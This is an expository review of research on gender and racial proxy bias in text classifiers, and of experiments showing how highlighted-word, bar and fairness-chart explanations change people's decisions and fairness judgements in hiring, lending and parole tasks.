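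Greco and colleagues also tested occupation classifiers on *Bias in Bios*. For nurses, the number of gender-related words among the top 400 fell from 11 to 2. As in their other tests, they defined fairness as not using protected words and measured it by counting those words. They did not report whether the classifiers became better at recognising male nurses, or whether errors in toxicity classification became more equal between groups.

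Penalising or deleting words doesn't always strengthen their proxies. In Kennedy and colleagues' classifier, "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of hateful words, and "mosques" and "muhammad", which were not on the penalised list, fell 260 and 635 places. Words such as "infection" and "poisoned" rose, which the researchers took as a sign that the classifier had learned more from context. But "stayed" and "ought", which have no obvious connection with hate, also rose.

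Checking the shortlist is a better test than checking a list of words, because it would reveal a harmful substitute that nobody had thought of. If the recruitment system had switched from "she" to "softball", the 500 would still have included too few women. But a single outcome measure can also mislead. When Wang and colleagues penalised racial words, one version of BERT ended up with a larger gap in false alarms.

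### Less visible gender, unchanged decisions

A developer might instead check whether the altered texts still reveal gender. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, using 8,992 letters for applicants to an American medical residency programme. They trained language models to predict each applicant's gender, first with only the names removed from the letters, and then with male words such as "he" and "father" replaced by their female counterparts.

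The researchers then used SHAP to find the words that still indicated gender. These included "humanitarian" and "delightful" for women and "military" and "humble" for men. They masked the ten strongest nouns, verbs and adjectives for each gender and retrained the models.

Because 69% of the letters were about men, a model could reach 69% accuracy by always answering "male". Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for women and men, is more informative. Always answering "male" gives a macro F1 of 0.41, and randomly answering "male" 69% of the time would give about 0.50.

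| Letters | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names removed | 0.999 | – | – |
| Explicit indicators replaced | 0.577 | 0.553 | 0.561 |
| Top SHAP words also masked | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.408 |

Masking up to 60 words made little difference to RoBERTa or to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The large drop for Llama 2 apparently came from the model answering "male" every time, since its accuracy rose to 69%. The drop doesn't show that the letters no longer contained information about gender, because the other two models could still detect a little.

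Masking words can also hide an applicant's merits. Alexander and colleagues found that masking "leadership", a word they had identified by comparing word frequencies, changed DistilBERT's gender prediction from male to female more often than the reverse. A selection committee would presumably want to know about an applicant's leadership, and they warn that neutralising such words hides positive qualities and important experiences. They had no data on who was admitted, so their results show how well a model can guess gender but not how fair the admissions decisions were.

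Brandl and colleagues neutralised pronouns, titles and names in medical biographies, then tested how well a second model could identify gender from the occupation classifier's internal representation. The second model's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 65.4%, but the gap between the classifier's macro F1 for men and for women grew from 2.0 to 4.2 points. The increase in the gap is uncertain because the 1,000 test biographies probably included only about 20 male nurses.

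On their lopsided collection of male surgeons and female nurses, the same repair reduced the difference from 11.3 points to 0.4 and raised the F1 score for male nurses from 0 to 61.5. As in the recruitment experiment, gender had been an easy shortcut that was useless for classifying the test cases.

Explanations can be made to look less biased without changing any of the classifier's decisions. In *INTERFAIR* (Majumder, He and McAuley, 2022), ten people corrected a classifier's explanations for 500 biographies by typing remarks such as that a name has nothing to do with a profession. The software then adjusted the importance of the words. In one version, it had to keep every predicted occupation the same, but the F1 of a gender detector that saw only the words in the explanation still fell from 0.38 to as low as 0.30.

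### Proxies without a list

All these repairs require a person or program to decide which words are suspicious. For texts with no explicit indicator of the protected attribute, *Discovering and Mitigating Indirect Bias in Attention-Based Model Explanations* describes an alternative that uses a helper model trained to predict the attribute from the same texts. If the main classifier and the helper both place high attention weights on the same tokens, the main classifier may be relying on proxies.

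To measure the overlap, the researchers add up the attention that each token receives in each model. They take the top $k$ percent of tokens from both and divide the number of shared tokens by the number of tokens in either set. They repeat this for different values of $k$ and use the area under the resulting curve, where 1 means that the two models rank the tokens identically. The repair adds a penalty for similar attention:

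$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \cos(A_f, A_g)^2$$

Here $A_f$ and $A_g$ are the attention weights of the main classifier and the helper. The helper determines which tokens count as suspicious, so no list is needed.

They tested this on Amazon book reviews, where the helper predicted the reviewer's gender, and on comments, where it predicted whether the comment was about men or women. They measured the difference between the groups in the share of texts that received a given label. This difference is 0 under demographic parity.

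| Classifier | Reviews: accuracy | Reviews: difference | Reviews: overlap | Comments: accuracy | Comments: difference | Comments: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.936 | 0.194 | 0.775 | 0.843 | 0.192 | 0.740 |
| Adversarial training | 0.762 | 0.074 | 0.727 | 0.792 | 0.030 | 0.712 |
| Adversarial training and penalty | 0.724 | 0.082 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.033 | 0.590 |

Adversarial training made the outcomes more equal but barely changed the overlap. Adding the penalty greatly reduced the overlap but made the outcomes slightly less equal and lowered accuracy further. The researchers acknowledge that the penalty can't guarantee fair outcomes, because the layers after attention can still use the biased information. They did not test the penalty without adversarial training.

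They treat an overlap of about 0.5 as a sign that no indirect bias remains. But two random selections of tokens would give an overlap of about 0.39, so 0.55 still indicates some similarity. That similarity may have little to do with gender, since two versions of BERT might attend to the same tokens whatever they are predicting. Comparing the classifier with a helper trained on an unrelated task would help settle this.

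### Do fairer models give better explanations?

Brandl and colleagues also tested whether making a model fairer improves its explanations, and whether improving its explanations makes it fairer. They compared an ordinary classifier with five methods meant to increase fairness and three meant to produce better explanations. The three explanation methods select a small part of the text and base the prediction only on that part. For the biographies, they measured fairness as the difference in macro F1 between men and women. They evaluated the explanations by their faithfulness and by how many of the words marked by human annotators they included.

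Only one fairness method, which discourages overconfident predictions, clearly reduced the difference between men and women, from 2.0 points to 1.0. Its explanations were no more faithful, and they recovered 49.4% of the words people had marked, down from 52.0%. The three explanation methods recovered between 44.3% and 50.7% of these words, and two of them increased the difference between men and women to about 3 points.

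The researchers repeated the comparison on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, grouping them by whether the defendant state was Eastern European. The explanation methods recovered more of the paragraphs marked as relevant, up to 57.1% instead of 48.8%, but the difference in performance between the two groups grew from 0.2 points to between 0.6 and 2.5. Brandl and colleagues conclude that fairness and the quality of explanations are independent. But most of the differences are small, and the test sets contained only 1,000 biographies and 500 cases, so the researchers could have missed a weak relationship.

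## What do readers conclude from highlighted words, and how do they then decide?

A person often looks at the highlights before accepting or rejecting the model's recommendation. Even a perfectly faithful highlight helps only if that person reads the colours correctly and draws the right conclusion from them.

### Misreading the colours

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from online reviews. The coloured words in each sentence supposedly explained a model's judgement of whether the review was positive. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The colours were random because the researchers wanted to know how people interpret them, regardless of whether the underlying scores made sense.

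The strength of the colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But ratings also rose with a word's length, up to about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word fills a larger coloured box. They were lower in longer sentences and rose gradually as participants worked through the series. Participants also rated a word as less important when other words in the sentence had stronger colours, even if its own colour was the same.

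Participants' own opinions also influenced their ratings. They gave higher ratings to words that expressed strong feelings, which they would presumably have used themselves to judge a review. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7, unsure why it would matter. Another wrote that the model "probably didn't even notice" a surname with little visible colour.

These habits could make bias harder to find. "She" is a short word, and in a long biography with a brightly highlighted "surgery" it may look less important than its colour indicates. Pale colours are a particular problem because some participants treated them as no colour at all. A reader might therefore disregard all ten of the faintly gendered words that together reversed a prediction in the earlier example.

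Schuff and colleagues ran two more studies, one with German sentences and a supposed fact-checking model, the other with real integrated-gradients scores. Apart from colour, only word length affected the ratings in all three studies. Showing the scores as bars instead of colours removed the effect of word length.

Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, replicated the effect of word length with 100 new participants and sentences from Wikipedia. They also found that a word's colour affects how people read the next word. In "New York", a strongly coloured "New" could make "York" seem more important, while a strongly coloured neighbour from outside the phrase could make it seem less important. The pattern was different when the colours came from SHAP instead of a random generator, so it is hard to predict how a brightly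 coloured "women's" would affect a reader's impression of "health". The researchers present their result only as proof that such effects exist.

None of these participants had to judge whether a model discriminated. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) asked three graduate students whether gender had influenced the predictions of two models, both of which used gender. The students said yes for 66% of predictions when the highlights showed gender's influence and for none when the highlights did not.

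### Same recommendations, different highlights

Schoeffer and colleagues studied what people do after forming such an impression. They recruited 600 people online and gave each 14 biographies from *Bias in Bios*. Participants saw a classifier's recommendation, "professor" or "teacher", and then decided for themselves, earning a bonus of five pence for each correct answer. In *Bias in Bios*, 55% of the professors are men and 60% of the teachers are women.

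One group saw no highlights, another saw highlighted words related to the two jobs, and the third saw highlighted words related to gender. All three groups received the same recommendations. Since the researchers assigned people to groups at random, differences between the groups' decisions can be attributed to the highlights.

To create the highlights, the researchers trained two bag-of-words classifiers on separate vocabularies and explained them with LIME. Both vocabularies came from the 5,000 most common words in the biographies. The task vocabulary consisted of the 543 words that were more common among professors or teachers than in any of the other 26 occupations, in both women's and men's biographies. Examples include "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd".

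To build the gendered vocabulary, the researchers trained a model to guess gender from the biographies of equal numbers of female professors, male professors, female teachers and male teachers. They kept the 214 words with the largest weights, which included pronouns, "husband" and "wife", but also "dance", "art" and "engineering". Because the list mixes explicit indicators of gender with proxies, the experiment can't separate readers' reactions to the two.

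Some of the gendered words were also reasonable evidence of a person's job. On a test set with equal numbers of professors and teachers, the classifier that used gendered words had an F1 of 0.77, and the one that used task words had 0.87. A classifier given only each person's gender would have been right about 58% of the time. Words like "engineering" probably helped because they indicate what someone teaches and at what level.

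The researchers looked for biographies on which both classifiers made the same recommendation with similar confidence, never above 80%. Of 16,221 biographies, 690 met these and a few other conditions, and the researchers chose the final 14 by hand:

| Person | Recommendation | Correct? | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female teacher | Teacher | Yes | 3 |
| Female professor | Teacher | No | 3 |
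| Female professor | Professor | Yes | 1 |
| Male teacher | Teacher | Yes | 1 |
| Male teacher | Professor | No | 3 |
| Male professor | Professor | Yes | 3 |

All six errors follow the stereotype that professors are men and teachers are women. The researchers left out errors in the other direction because they wanted to test whether people would correct the kind of mistake a biased classifier usually makes.

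### More overrides, but no better aimed

A decision against the recommendation is an override. Schoeffer and colleagues distinguish four kinds of reliance, according to whether the person followed the recommendation and whether it was right:

| | Person follows it | Person overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | Correct adherence | Detrimental override |
| Recommendation is wrong | Detrimental adherence | Corrective override |

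A person decides accurately by either following a correct prediction (correct adherence) or overriding a wrong one (corrective override). If highlights helped people spot errors, corrective overrides would rise relative to overrides of correct predictions (detrimental overrides).

Participants were right 59.5% of the time without highlights, 56.9% with highlighted task words and 58.0% with highlighted gendered words, and the differences were not statistically significant. Someone who accepted all 14 recommendations would have been right 57.1% of the time.

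Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary published by the University of Texas, reports that people who saw gendered words highlighted overrode the classifier's recommendations 4.5 percentage points more often than people who saw task words highlighted. The gendered-word group also made significantly more detrimental overrides than people who saw no highlights. Neither kind of highlight improved the ratio of corrective to detrimental overrides.

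### How the gap narrowed

The researchers assumed that professors have a higher status than teachers, so they called mistaking a professor for a teacher a demotion and the reverse a promotion. Without highlights, participants demoted 41.3% of the female professors and 21.9% of the male ones, a gap of 19.3 points before rounding. They promoted 58.9% of the male teachers and 39.9% of the female ones, a gap of 19.0 points.

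When participants saw highlighted gendered words, the gap in demotions fell to 9.7 points, and the gap in promotions shrank by less. Their decisions became considerably fairer by a common measure of outcome fairness, but they were no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

Some arithmetic explains how this is possible. Consider only the twelve biographies for which the classifier followed the stereotype and recommended "teacher" for a woman or "professor" for a man. Let $c_w$ be the share of wrong recommendations about women that people override and $d_w$ the share of right ones, with $c_m$ and $d_m$ for men. People demote a female professor when they fail to override a wrong recommendation, and a male professor when they override a right one. For teachers it is the other way round. The gaps are therefore

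$$\text{demotions: } (1-c_w) - d_m \qquad\quad \text{promotions: } (1-c_m) - d_w$$

Half of these twelve recommendations are wrong for each gender, so accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{(c_w - d_w) + (c_m - d_m)}{4}$$

Accuracy depends on the differences between corrective and detrimental overrides. But every kind of override is subtracted when the gaps are calculated, so each one narrows a gap whether it corrects an error or causes one. If people became more suspicious and overrode all these recommendations 5 points more often, right and wrong alike, both gaps would shrink by 10 points and accuracy would not change.

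Similarly, participants in the experiment who saw gendered words highlighted demoted fewer of the female professors but more of the male ones, and both changes narrowed the gap. Their suspicion helped women whom the classifier had wrongly labelled teachers, but it also made male professors whom the classifier had labelled correctly more likely to be demoted.

Highlighted task words had the opposite effect. Participants were less willing to reject the recommendation "professor" for a man. They corrected fewer of the male teachers whom the classifier had labeled professors, and they changed fewer male professors to teachers. They also labeled more female teachers as professors, but the increase for men was larger, so both gender gaps were wider than in the group without highlights. The task words made the stereotyped recommendations look well founded, although six of them were wrong.

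People corrected most of the classifier's gender gap without highlights. Accepting every recommendation would have labeled three of the four female professors as teachers and none of the three male ones, a gap of 75 points. People who saw no highlights reduced this to 19.3 points, partly because they rejected so many recommendations. They were also generally reluctant to call anyone a teacher, and overrode correct recommendations of "teacher" for men much more often than correct recommendations of "professor" for women.

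### Fairness ratings

After the last biography, participants who had seen highlights rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with three statements: that the system's procedures were free of bias, that those procedures upheld ethical standards, and that it was fair to consider the highlighted words. The average rating was 3.53 when task words were highlighted and 2.54 when gendered words were.

The lower rating is a reasonable judgment of the procedure, which the statements were about. It is weak evidence about outcomes, because both classifiers gave everyone in the experiment the same recommendations, including the same six errors. The participants seem to have applied fairness through unawareness.

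Participants who gave the lowest fairness ratings had overridden 52% of the recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave the highest. Corrective and detrimental overrides both rose as ratings fell, so participants who thought the system less fair disagreed with it more often without making better decisions. De-Arteaga told Gallaga that such explanations can build a false sense of trust. The figures suggest that they can also make people suspicious without helping them tell which recommendations are wrong.

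It is less clear that the low opinion caused the overrides. The researchers randomly assigned the highlights but not the opinions, and asked for ratings only at the end so the questions would not influence the decisions. Someone who had disagreed with the classifier on half of the biographies may have called it unfair partly for that reason.

### Would it be the same elsewhere?

The choice of biographies limits what the study can show. Because every error followed the stereotype, any increase in suspicion was likely to make the outcomes more equal. And because six of the 14 recommendations were wrong, indiscriminate overrides reduced accuracy only slightly. They would reduce it much more with a better classifier. If a classifier is right 87% of the time and someone overrides 40% of its recommendations, whether or not they are right, accuracy falls to 57%.

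Each participant also saw only one kind of highlight, while a real classifier would often highlight "research" and "she" in the same text. Some of the detailed results are weak. For example, the increases in corrective overrides for women and in detrimental overrides for men both had p-values of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Schoeffer and colleagues warn against assuming that the same effects will occur in other settings.

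Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment exactly, but newer studies address some of its limits. One limit is that the participants were lay people, and a recruiter might use highlights better. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 lay people. Participants judged whether a tutor's written praise for a student was effective, with advice from GPT-4 that was right 80% of the time. In some rounds, GPT-4 also highlighted the passages it classified as good praise. These highlights were GPT-4's own selections, not attribution scores.

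The highlights had no significant effect on accuracy or on how often people followed wrong advice. They slowed decisions, from 6.9 to 12.6 seconds each for lay people and from 5.9 to 11.1 for tutors. Expertise made people more independent of the model but not more accurate. With highlights, the tutors were right 70.7% of the time and the lay people 76.2%, because the tutors more often rejected correct advice. The study did not examine bias, and judging praise is a different skill from noticing discrimination.

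The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) reports an experiment in which human-resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were just as likely to follow recommendations from a system that had not been designed to be fair as from one that had.

People may also dislike highlights for a reason unrelated to bias. Most participants in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, a 2026 study of software that detects fake reviews, judged highlighted words negatively because the colours were not connected to any reasoning, though a few valued the highlights as a quick aid. The lack of reasoning may also have affected Schoeffer and colleagues' participants, who could see that "research" counted towards "professor" but not whether that word should have decided the prediction.

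*When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) reports the closest recent experiment on biased advice. 294 people acted as hiring managers and chose between two candidates 60 times: 20 alone, 20 with AI recommendations and 20 alone again. When a man and a woman competed, the AI always recommended the man to some participants and always recommended the woman to others. Some participants also saw an explanation, for example that the system would have recommended the other candidate if that person's education had been better. Only the candidates' photographs indicated their gender, and the explanations mentioned only qualifications.

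Participants followed the system's recommendation 70% of the time when the candidates were about equally qualified. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything about the system, only 8 of the 294 mentioned the gender bias. In the final round, people who had seen recommendations without explanations continued to favour the same gender as the system, while those who had also seen explanations tended to favour the other gender.

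This seems to conflict with the result for task words, which strengthened stereotyped decisions. But Schoeffer and colleagues measured decisions made while people could see the recommendation, whereas Kuhl and Bush found the reversal after the recommendations had stopped. Kuhl and Bush also used sentences about what would have changed the outcome, not highlights. Both experiments showed that explanations mentioning only qualifications can change how people treat men and women.

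Schoeffer and colleagues suggest telling decision-makers directly how fair a system is, instead of leaving them to infer it from words. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, with 48 lay people who decided whether to grant parole. Participants made decisions without AI, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the system's ethnic bias. The recommendations and the bias figures were simulated. Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions, but the average gap between a participant's rates of denying parole to Black and white candidates fell from 27.1 percentage points without AI to 18.8 with recommendations and 14.4 with the chart added.

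The researchers conclude that the chart made decisions fairer, but chance could produce the same pattern. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart, and the researchers measured the size of each person's gap but ignored its direction. Measured this way, the average gap shrinks as people make more decisions, even if nobody is biased. Someone who tossed a coin for every candidate would have average gaps of 27.3, 19.6 and 14.0 points, respectively. The researchers had dismissed this problem after running a simulation, but the coin-toss figures are so close to their experimental results that the experiment provides little evidence that the chart helped.

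## Can readers recognise a proxy, and does telling them about it help?

Anyone who sees "she" highlighted can tell that a classifier responds to gender, but a reader who sees "Bryn Mawr College" highlighted can tell only if they know it is a women's college. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice gender bias when college is the proxy, and whether telling them about the link between college and gender improves their decisions.

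### A loan model with a known bias

Participants judged whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. The researchers took about 14,000 real loans from the lending website Prosper. The data did not include the borrowers' gender. The researchers invented one for each borrower so that 40% of the women and 60% of the men had repaid on time. They then assigned each borrower a university according to gender. Most of the universities had similar numbers of women and men, but some were women's colleges.

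The researchers trained models that add up weighted features, much as a bag-of-words classifier adds up the weights of words. Some models used the loan applicant's gender, and others used the applicant's university. Participants saw six entries about each applicant: the loan amount, its purpose, the applicant's occupation, employment status and state, and either gender or university.

The explanations were bars beside these table entries, not highlighted words. Blue bars marked entries that counted towards repaying on time, red bars marked entries that counted towards paying late, and the length of each bar showed how much the entry counted. The bars came straight from the model's weights, so the scores were faithful, although the model also used nine entries that participants did not see.

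The analysis covers 350 people, 206 with bars and 144 without. Each judged ten applicants, five women and five men, after seeing the model's predictions. The researchers measured the fairness of each person's decisions by demographic parity, expressed as a ratio:

$$\text{parity} = \frac{P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{woman})}{P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{man})}$$

The model always accepted two of the five women and three of the five men, so its own parity was 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Anyone who agreed with every prediction would have the same parity.

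Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the system was fair across genders. Next, they all received a bias disclosure, which gave the model's acceptance rates for women and men and explained that the ratio should be at least 80%. Some of those who had seen universities also received a correlation disclosure, a chart showing which universities were more associated with women and which with men. The rest learned only that models can discriminate through proxies, with zip codes and race as the example. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

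### People noticed gender but not the university

The table shows how the bars and the disclosures changed people's ratings and decisions. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

| What people received | Bias through | Fairness rating | Women accepted (points) | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | Gender | −0.89 | −13 | −0.13 |
| Bars | University | (+0.11) | −7 | −0.10 |
| Bias disclosure, no bars | Gender | (−0.29) | (+6) | (+0.09) |
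| Bias disclosure, no bars | University | (−0.21) | (+3) | (+0.04) |
| Both disclosures, no bars | University | −0.42 | (+8) | (+0.06) |
| Bias disclosure, with bars | Gender | (−0.01) | +8 | (+0.09) |
| Bias disclosure, with bars | University | −0.43 | +7 | +0.10 |
| Both disclosures, with bars | University | −0.66 | +10 | +0.16 |

When the model used gender, the bars lowered its fairness rating by almost one point. The share of people who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the model rose by 33 percentage points. The bars changed neither figure significantly when the model used the university.

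Yet recognising the bias did not stop people from following it. The bars made decisions less equal in both cases because people accepted fewer women and about as many men as before. With five women in each set, a drop of 13 points means about two fewer women accepted for every three participants.

The bars also raised accuracy, by 4 points for gender and 2 for the university, but this is not evidence of better judgment. Because the genders were invented, the researchers had to estimate how likely each applicant was to repay, and they based the estimate partly on the gender or university they had assigned. Suppose half of all borrowers repay, and a woman and a man have identical other details that suggest even odds. This method gives the woman a 40% chance of repaying and the man a 60% chance, so rejecting more women automatically raises the measured accuracy.

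### What the disclosures changed

Without bars, neither disclosure significantly changed parity or the share of women accepted. People who learned which universities were women's colleges rated the model as less fair. They also wrongly accepted more applicants, which lowered their accuracy by 2 points, but their parity rose by only 0.06. Goyal and colleagues suggest that these people knew the model was biased but not which predictions to overturn.

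When people saw the bars, the disclosures did lead them to accept more women. In the university version, both disclosures together raised parity by 0.16, and the bias disclosure alone by 0.10. In the gender version, the increase in parity narrowly missed statistical significance.

People who had bars and both disclosures ended up with a parity only 0.03 higher than people who had no bars or disclosures, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The disclosures mostly offset the drop in parity that the bars caused. So the researchers don't recommend the combination as a way to make decisions fairer, but they do recommend disclosures to anyone who is going to show explanations anyway.

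The evidence that disclosures work better with bars is also weaker than it looks. The increase of 0.16 with bars is significant and the increase of 0.06 without them is not, but the difference between the two is 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.06, and could be due to chance. No group judged the second ten applicants without a disclosure, so some of the improvement may have come from the questions after the first ten about whether the system was fair across genders and which entries might have caused a gender bias.

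### Why a reason makes a biased prediction easier to accept

Participants wrote why they agreed or disagreed with some of the predictions. Some of those who saw universities without bars used their own ideas about the schools. One had never heard of Kenyon College, and another thought a mixed college was not particularly prestigious, although the model counted it in the applicant's favour.

Participants who saw the bars tended to adopt the model's assessments. One wrote of an applicant from a women's college that she "didn't go to a good college", while others called the mixed colleges good universities. A red bar beside a college's name shows that the college counted against the applicant but not why, and poor quality is a more obvious explanation than the college being for women.

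When the bar was beside "gender", many participants wrote that they had ignored that bar. Those who mentioned gender when judging a woman usually predicted that she would pay on time or gave a neutral answer. But ignoring gender still left five other bars, and one participant who rejected a woman explained that the negatives "aside from gender still point towards being late". Others counted all the bars. Even after the disclosures, some predicted late payment because the negatives outnumbered the positives, in cases where leaving out the biased bar would have reversed the balance.

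Knowing about the proxy did not always lead to a correction either. One participant who had received only the bias disclosure suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but did not know how to recognise discrimination from the charts. Some who had seen the chart of universities couldn't remember which were mixed. Many recognised the bias and then chose the neutral answer, which the researchers counted as agreement with the model. One participant trusted the system even after learning of its bias, saying that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

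These comments fit the theory that explanations help people rationalise a biased prediction, but they don't prove it. People wrote them after deciding, so a remark about a bad college may be a justification they thought of afterwards. The researchers found the comments by searching for words such as "university" and "gender", which would have missed anyone who relied on the bar without mentioning it.

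Participants who had said at the start that they trusted AI systems rated the university model, but not the gender model, as fairer than other participants did. The bars also made the university model seem more predictable, by 0.69 points on the five-point scale, but did not make its bias more visible.

### Coloured entries and rental prices

Wang, Liang and Yin, in *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness* (2023), found a similar effect with colours instead of bars. Their 459 participants acted as travel agents and bid for one-night stays in real Airbnb listings from New York. Each listing was a table of 21 entries, including the host's race. A model predicted the lowest price the host would accept. Some participants also saw each entry coloured by its SHAP value, red if it raised the predicted price and blue if it lowered it, with darker colours for larger effects.

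The researchers trained two models, one to make similar predictions for Black and white hosts and the other without that constraint. The colours for the more biased model consistently marked a Black host as a reason for a lower price, so the bias was visible.

The researchers measured fairness by subtracting the average bid to white hosts from the average bid to Black hosts, with each bid expressed as a share of the client's budget. On two nearly identical listings, one from a Black host and one from a white host, the median difference was 0 without colours and −0.036 with them. On a budget of 200 dollars, that is about 7 dollars less for the Black host. Across all ten listings, the model's bias mattered much more than the colours. The median went from −0.011 to −0.023 when colours were added, and from −0.004 to −0.082 when the model was more biased.

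The study also measured how far the model pulled each bid away from what people would have offered on their own:

$$I = \frac{b - c}{a - c}$$

Here $b$ is the bid, $a$ is the model's prediction and $c$ is the average bid for the same listing from participants without a model. If $c$ is 120 dollars, the model predicts 100 and a participant bids 110, the influence is 0.5. When the more biased model predicted a price below $c$, it influenced bids to Black hosts more than bids to white hosts, with a median difference of 0.092. For the less biased model, the difference was −0.004. The colours seemed to increase this disparity, but the result was not quite significant (p = 0.061).

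Wang, Liang and Yin suspect that the colours made the bias look like a pattern the model had discovered in the data. Some participants may also have followed the model because it was profitable, whether or not they thought it fair. They earned half of whatever they saved from the client's budget, and comparable listings from Black hosts were cheaper, at 135 dollars on average against 162.

When participants in this experiment bid on ten more listings without a model, the researchers found no significant differences between any of the groups. Goyal and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that the effect lasts after people lose access to the model, but the results don't support that.

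### From table entries to highlighted words

People failed to notice the university bias, and they would probably miss similar bias in text. A classifier uses a word as a proxy only if the word influences the decision and is associated with a group, and neither a bar nor a colour shows that association. Readers have to recognise it from their own knowledge, which is easy for "husband" but hard for a word that is only slightly more common in women's biographies.

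Proxies are in some ways harder to recognise in text. Participants in the loan experiment had six labelled entries to consider, only one of which was a strong proxy, whereas a biography has dozens of words, many of which may be weak proxies. A word's meaning, unlike an entry's, can also depend on the words next to it, as "health" means something different after "women's". And people judge the strength of a colour less reliably than the length of a bar, because they confuse it with the length of the word.

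In other ways, proxies are easier to recognise in text. "Women's college" comes much closer to stating a gender than "Bryn Mawr" does. Readers of a full biography can usually also tell the person's gender from the pronouns, even if the developer has hidden them from the classifier. By contrast, participants in the university version of the loan experiment never saw the applicant's gender and had to infer both halves of the connection.

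The effect on decisions is less certain to carry over, because in the biography experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues, highlighting gendered words had the opposite effect and narrowed the gap between women and men. One possible reason is that those participants saw only gendered words highlighted, so they had little else in the explanation to justify the recommendation. In the loan experiment, gender was one of six bars, so a reader could reject it and still find reasons to agree. Ordinary highlighted text resembles the loan experiment more closely in this respect, because it colours words like "research" as well as "she".

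### Adding the association to the display

A display could show the missing association next to the word. If "husband" were highlighted in red, for example, the display could show that the word appears in 10% of women's biographies and 2% of men's. Readers would also not have to remember a chart, which the participants had to do for the universities.

The closest evidence from text comes from the dialect experiment by Sap and colleagues, in which people who were told that a tweet was probably in African American English rated it as less offensive. This is a kind of correlation disclosure, since it tells readers which group a way of writing is associated with. But the participants were rating tweets, not checking a classifier's decisions.

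Showing readers only the association could also make them too suspicious. Sharma mentions a US Federal Reserve definition by which a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its link with a group. The universities in the loan data fit this definition because the researchers generated them from gender alone. "Women's health" does not fit it if the phrase also indicates a surgeon's specialty. A display that reported only how much more often women use the phrase would encourage readers to dismiss relevant experience. To avoid this, it would have to give separate figures for women and men within each occupation.

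Labels on single words would also miss words that are each weakly associated with gender and reveal it only in combination. The display would have to treat such words as a set and report the set's overall association with gender and its combined score.

Daish and colleagues designed a chart that could handle such sets, although they made it for tables of criminal records. A dashed line marks the model's overall bias, and a bar for each feature shows how much that feature contributes to it. They propose calculating the contribution of feature $j$ as

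$$i_j = S - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} S_{kj}$$

$S$ is the gap between two groups on some measure, such as the true positive rate. $S_{kj}$ is the gap after the $k$-th random shuffle of that feature's values among everyone in the data, and $K$ is the number of shuffles. Shuffling removes the information the feature carries, so if the gap shrinks, the feature was contributing to it.

For text, an auditor could delete "women's" from every biography instead of shuffling it. If the gap among surgeons fell from 16.5 points to 15 (an invented figure), the word would account for 1.5 points. The auditor could also delete ten weak proxies together. The change in the gap measures an effect on the group, which the colours in one biography can't show. Like occlusion, though, this method can miss words that are redundant with each other.

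Readers may struggle with such a chart. Even after watching a short video about it, participants in the parole experiment correctly identified the amount of bias only 65% of the time and the disadvantaged group 60% of the time. They also gave the system with the chart a lower score for ease of use, 65 out of 100 compared with 73 for recommendations alone. Because the researchers generated the charts at random, the experiment couldn't show whether an accurate chart helps people identify wrong recommendations.

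### Adding error rates by group

A highlight explains one prediction, so it can't show that a classifier recognises 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female ones. A display could include these rates. The bias disclosure in the loan experiment gave acceptance rates instead, which don't distinguish a model that makes more mistakes about women from one that reflects a real difference between the groups.

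Separating the figures by group matters. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted failure for every Black man and success for everyone else. Its overall accuracy of 93.7% sounds high, but predicting success for everyone would have achieved 94.8%.

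The researchers showed 83 people eight of the model's predictions and varied how much accurate but unhelpful information each person saw. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who developed the model. Another group also saw the model's accuracy. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's grades and other details, and short profiles of similar candidates.

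People with the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the others. Of the 28 people with the barest display, 12 mentioned a problem with race or gender, and people with the fullest display were less likely to do so. Nobody in any group worked out that the model used only race and gender.

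The model correctly classified none of the Black men who passed the exam and all of the other candidates who passed. One more line in the display giving these figures would have exposed the discrimination. The researchers deliberately left out such figures, so the experiment didn't test how people would react to them. It did find that a fuller display can make a discriminatory model more persuasive, even when all the information displayed is true.

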